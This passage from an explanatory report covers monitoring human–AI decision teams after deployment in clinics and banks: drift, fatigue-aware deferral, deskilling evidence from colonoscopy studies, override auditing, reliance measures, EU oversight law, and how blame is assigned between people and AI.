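6. Were the people and the model the ones who will do the job? MASAI tested version 1.7.0 of a program called Transpara, according to Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, and its final results appeared more than three years after the last woman joined. A clinic buying a later version should check how the two versions compare on its own past scans. The Colorado teams discussed each case as a group, and a county where one worker decides alone shouldn't assume it would get the same benefit.

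## Monitoring the pairing in use and assigning responsibility

A trial tests one version of a model with particular people and cases. After launch all of these change, so a division of decisions between people and the model that was right at first can become wrong even if nobody changes it.

### Why a good division stops working

Suppliers update their models, and a more accurate version can be less useful to a team if it makes mistakes on the same cases as the staff, as the joint error table showed.

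The cases may also differ from those the developers used. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a sepsis model that was already in clinical use when researchers independently tested it. Its AUC was only 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Clinicians can notice when a single alert contradicts what they see at the bedside, but routine use hadn't revealed that the model's risk estimates were unreliable overall.

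Sometimes the team's results get worse even though the person and the model are each performing as well as before. In the skin example, the doctor and the model together get 875 of 1,000 lesions right. Suppose the clinic starts to receive 400 typical, 400 atypical and 200 unpigmented lesions, instead of 500, 400 and 100. With the same routing rule and the same accuracy on each type of lesion, the team now gets 384 + 320 + 150 = 854 right. The drop comes entirely from the harder mix of cases, and the rule is still the best one available. A manager who saw only the total might replace the model unnecessarily.

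People change too, both within a working day and over months.

### Changes over a working day

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) replaces the routing rule's fixed estimate of the person's accuracy with one that varies over time. It cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning.

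Such changes affect the routing only when the person's accuracy crosses the model's. Suppose the doctor's 77.5% accuracy on atypical lesions is an average of 83% before lunch and 72% afterwards, while the model's accuracy is 80% all day. A rule based on the doctor's average leaves all 400 atypical lesions to the model, which gets 320 right. Sending the morning's 200 to the doctor and the afternoon's 200 to the model would get 166 + 160 = 326 right. On unpigmented lesions, the doctor's accuracy could fall from 80% to 70% and still be far above the model's 50%, so the rule wouldn't need to change.

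To measure the effect of ignoring drift, Mou and colleagues simulated people whose accuracy at labelling photographs rose and fell like that of three real annotators. A rule that ignored these changes over time lowered team accuracy by 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points. The losses were similar when the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers, although the smallest could be due to chance. On chest X-rays, allowing for drift raised the team's average AUC from 0.792 to 0.837. The gain would probably be smaller in a real hospital, because the radiologist was simulated and the researchers exaggerated a published pattern of fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart.

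One of the time-aware rules used a separate setting for each point in the session. Another also tracked whether the person's recent answers were right, and did about equally well. Without that feedback, performance on the photographs fell by at most 0.36 points, so a clinic could probably get most of the benefit from a timetable based on its own records. Feedback helped more when someone departed from their usual pattern.

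A rule that stops sending cases to a tired doctor can't detect when the doctor has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest still sending the doctor an occasional case to check, which is another use for the small random sample recommended earlier.

### Whether using a model erodes skill

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced a model to highlight possible growths. Once the model was in place, the date determined whether it was on or off. The study compared colonoscopies from the three months before the model arrived with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

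The share of examinations that found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

On days when the model was on, the rate was 25.3%. A hospital comparing only "on" and "off" days would credit the model with a gain of about 3 points, but before the model was introduced, the doctors' rate was 3 points higher than their "on" rate. Either difference could be due to chance. Still, if exposure to a model lowers unaided performance, a human-alone baseline collected after launch will make the model look more helpful than it is. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may have inflated the benefits reported in some randomised trials.

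The study has serious weaknesses. It had no comparison group of doctors who never used the model. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have helped to distinguish changed habits from lost skill. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination didn't change.

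Later evidence is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with a model. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before | With the model | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
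| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept part of their gain, but this is mostly because the three with the lowest rates at the start performed only 56 of the 476 examinations in the last phase. After allowing for differences between doctors, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from the first phase to the last in either group. However, the results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the Polish one.

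The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) describes a three-year study of more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies, in which Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unaided detection. The study took place at a single centre, and its team included developers of the model.

Nobody has yet shown that these models cause a lasting loss of skill, and the Polish researchers called their own study hypothesis-generating in a published reply to critics. But a hospital can guard against this cheaply. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, recommend separately auditing performance with and without the model and scheduling regular practice with it switched off. They argue that doctors may reasonably shift their attention to other parts of a task when a tool does one part well. This shift becomes dangerous if nobody preserves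 the skills needed when the tool is unavailable or wrong.

### A monitoring routine

A workable routine has four parts:

1. Record the person's answer before showing the advice. If this takes too long on every case, do it on a random sample.
2. Send a small random share of cases to both parties, with neither seeing the other's answer. Running the model silently on cases that people decide costs little, so most of the expense is in having people decide cases that normally go to the model.
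3. Score overrides and acceptances against the truth, separately for each kind of case.
4. Decide before launch which results will change the division, and who has the authority to change it.

The random sample takes time to become informative. If the model decides 1,000 cases a month and people also decide 5% of them, the clinic gets 50 paired answers a month. For a person who is right 80% of the time, the margin of error on their measured accuracy is about 11 percentage points after one month and 4.5 after six. A small clinic may need to sample a larger share of cases or pool its results with other clinics.

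An override rate is much easier to collect, but it says little by itself. In this invented example, two clinics each review 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations from the same model, which is wrong on 50 of them:

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Overrides that corrected the model | 32 | 12 |
| Overrides that replaced a right answer | 8 | 28 |
| Model errors that staff accepted | 18 | 38 |
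| Errors by the team | 26 | 66 |

Reviewers prevent 24 errors at clinic A and add 16 at clinic B. A fall in the rate is as ambiguous as the high agreement rates in Utah's pilots, because staff may have stopped reading the cases.

Scoring only the overrides would also miss the model's errors that staff accepted, so the clinic needs to check a sample of acceptances. In lending, some outcomes are hidden because the lender can't observe whether rejected applicants would have repaid, a problem known as selective labels. A panel can review the files without knowing who recommended what, but its judgments are an imperfect substitute for the missing outcomes.

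An organisation should base its thresholds on the loss it has already chosen. A clinic, for example, should reconsider deferring unpigmented lesions to the doctor once the doctor's advantage on them no longer justifies the cost of a reading. The thresholds should also allow for chance, because a clinic that runs a separate test every month at the usual 5% level has about a 46% probability of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing has changed.

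A cumulative sum, the method Okumura and colleagues used, carries results over from month to month. Suppose a doctor normally makes errors on 20% of cases and the clinic wants to detect a rise to 30%. The clinic adds 0.75 to a running total for each error and subtracts 0.25 for each right answer, never letting the total go below zero. At the normal error rate, the total tends to fall back towards zero. At 30%, it rises by about 5 for every 100 cases. The clinic investigates when the total passes a limit. It can choose that limit by running the method on past records and checking how often false alarms occur.

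Because the routine keeps the parties' answers separate, it helps to show what has changed:

| What the records show | Probable cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| More errors in total, but not within any kind of case | A different mix of cases | Keep the rule, and check that staff have time for any extra deferrals |
| More model errors on one kind of case | The model or its data | Send that kind to people if they now do better |
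| Worse first answers at certain hours | Fatigue | Change the shifts, or defer fewer close cases at those hours |
| Worse first answers month after month | Less skill or less effort | Schedule practice without the model |
| Worse final decisions, although both parties' own answers are as good as before | The way people use the advice | Retrain staff or change the display |

When a supplier offers an update, the clinic can also run the new version on past cases and use the stored answers to build a new joint error table, without having anyone reread the cases. It still has to watch how staff respond to the update, since people who have learned where the old version fails may trust the new one in the wrong places.

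### Measuring readiness from interaction records

In March 2026, Lee proposed using records like these to judge whether a team is ready to work with a model. For each case, the log holds the person's first decision, the model's answer, the final decision, the true answer and the timing of each step, along with the person's confidence if available. The proposed measures cover decision quality, how people used the advice, what harm it did and whether any of this changed with experience.

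One of the most useful is the reliance slope:

share of the model's right answers that people accept − share of its wrong answers that they accept

Ana and Ben, the loan officers with identical accuracy, have very different slopes. Ana's final answer matches the model's in 94% of the cases where the model is right and 60% of those where it is wrong, so her slope is 34 percentage points. Ben's figures are 100% and 95%, so his slope is 5 points. Calculating the slope every month would show whether an officer was getting better at telling good advice from bad.

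A hospital can also measure staff conduct, such as how often they fail to escalate a case when its policy requires it, and how long they take to confirm or overrule the model's advice. But a quick decision may mean either inattention or an easy case.

Lee assembles measures from earlier research and reports no new data. Lee calls the paper a starting point and says the measures need validation in each field. The paper doesn't establish what score makes a team ready, or that teams with better scores later make fewer errors. A low slope isn't always a fault, because accepting every answer can be the best policy when nobody can recognise the model's errors. The measures are worth collecting to find problems, but there is no evidence yet for using them to decide whether a team is ready.

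### What European law requires of the person

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, some that are used in courts, and many medical devices.

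These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start taking effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems built into products (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). The delay was partly meant to give organisations time to obtain technical standards. These are still being prepared, so the details of what effective oversight will involve aren't yet clear.

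Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. The European Commission proposed rewording the article in November 2025, so organisations should check the current text.

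This affects the choice of arrangement. If a bank's routing rule lets the model refuse some applicants by itself, those refusals are solely automated even if officers decide all the other cases. Auditing a tenth of them afterwards leaves the other nine-tenths solely automated. Adding an officer may not be enough to avoid this either. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score.

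### Testing whether oversight is real

One objection to these rules is that an organisation can formally comply by appointing someone who approves everything. Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do, but an overseer can have all those abilities and rarely use them. Allan Tucker, an AI researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, noted that agreeing with the model can also feel less risky, because someone who overrules it and turns out to be wrong has to defend that choice.

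Organisations can find out whether this is happening by measuring what the overseer contributes. The simplest test compares the team's errors with those the model would have made without intervention, as in the example of the two clinics, where oversight at clinic B makes the decisions worse.

That test is weak when the model rarely errs, because even a careful reviewer will have little to correct. A hospital can also give reviewers archived cases in which it has deliberately replaced the model's recommendation with a wrong one. If a reviewer catches 10 of 40, their true catch rate is probably between 14% and 40%, so more than half of such errors would get through. The test probably overstates how many errors reviewers catch in normal use, because people who notice several wrong recommendations in one session will start to look harder.

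Neither Article 14 nor Article 22 expressly requires such a test. But without one, a regulator or a hospital board has only the job description as evidence that oversight works. If the test shows that reviewers contribute nothing, the organisation can give them more time or better information, or have them check only the kinds of case where they catch errors. Where the law allows, it can also admit that the model is making the decisions and design its safeguards accordingly.

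### Who gets the blame

Nominal oversight can also leave the overseer blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. The physicians whose names appear on Utah's automated prescriptions could end up in this position.

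*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 1,801 online participants in total, on how people assign responsibility. Each participant read about a team that processed bank loans, consisting of either a person and an AI system or two people. In the story, an audit found that the team had made a serious mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, or, in one version, a minor filing error. The story did not reveal which member had caused it. Participants divided responsibility between the two members on a scale where 100 put all of it on the person (in human teams, on one particular employee).

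| Whose responsibility, and for what | Partner was an AI | Partner was a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's own, discrimination (first experiment) | 48 | 41 |
| Participant's own, unaffordable loans | 59 | 48 |
| Participant's own, discrimination (fourth experiment) | 56 | 45 |
| Another employee's, discrimination | 64 | 55 |
| Another employee's, falsified finances | about 65 | 51 |
| Another employee's, filing error | 65 | 54 |

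The person received 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the partner was an AI than when it was a human colleague. People who imagined themselves in the team took less than half of the blame with a colleague, but about half or more with an AI.

Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see an AI as less free to choose its actions. In one experiment, differences in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. That is suggestive, but participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so they may have chosen ratings that justified the blame.

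The experiments support part of Elish's argument, namely that blame moves towards the person when the cause is unclear. They didn't test whether this still happens when records show that the person had almost no influence. They also weren't preregistered, and they measured what people said about imaginary cases in one industry, whereas a real inquiry would have more evidence and more at stake.

Concentrating some responsibility is useful because a patient or borrower needs somebody who must answer for the decision, though that person may not be at fault for it. A bank can make a named officer responsible for explaining refusals and correcting mistakes, and use its logs in internal inquiries to establish whether an error came from the model, the routing rule, the officer or a workload that left no time to check. Nyilasy and colleagues recommend settling in advance who can override the model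 and how staff should escalate a case. The bank should hold an officer at fault for missing an error only if the officer had the information, time and authority to catch it.

The same logs can harm the people they describe. Mou and colleagues warn that records of someone's accuracy over time could become a tool for monitoring individual workers, and recommend using them only for deferral decisions. That limit is probably too strict for a hospital that has to investigate a death. But routinely using the records in performance reviews could lead doctors to hide their use of AI, as in Ye's newsroom example. The organisation should therefore decide who can see individual records, and for what purpose, before collecting them.
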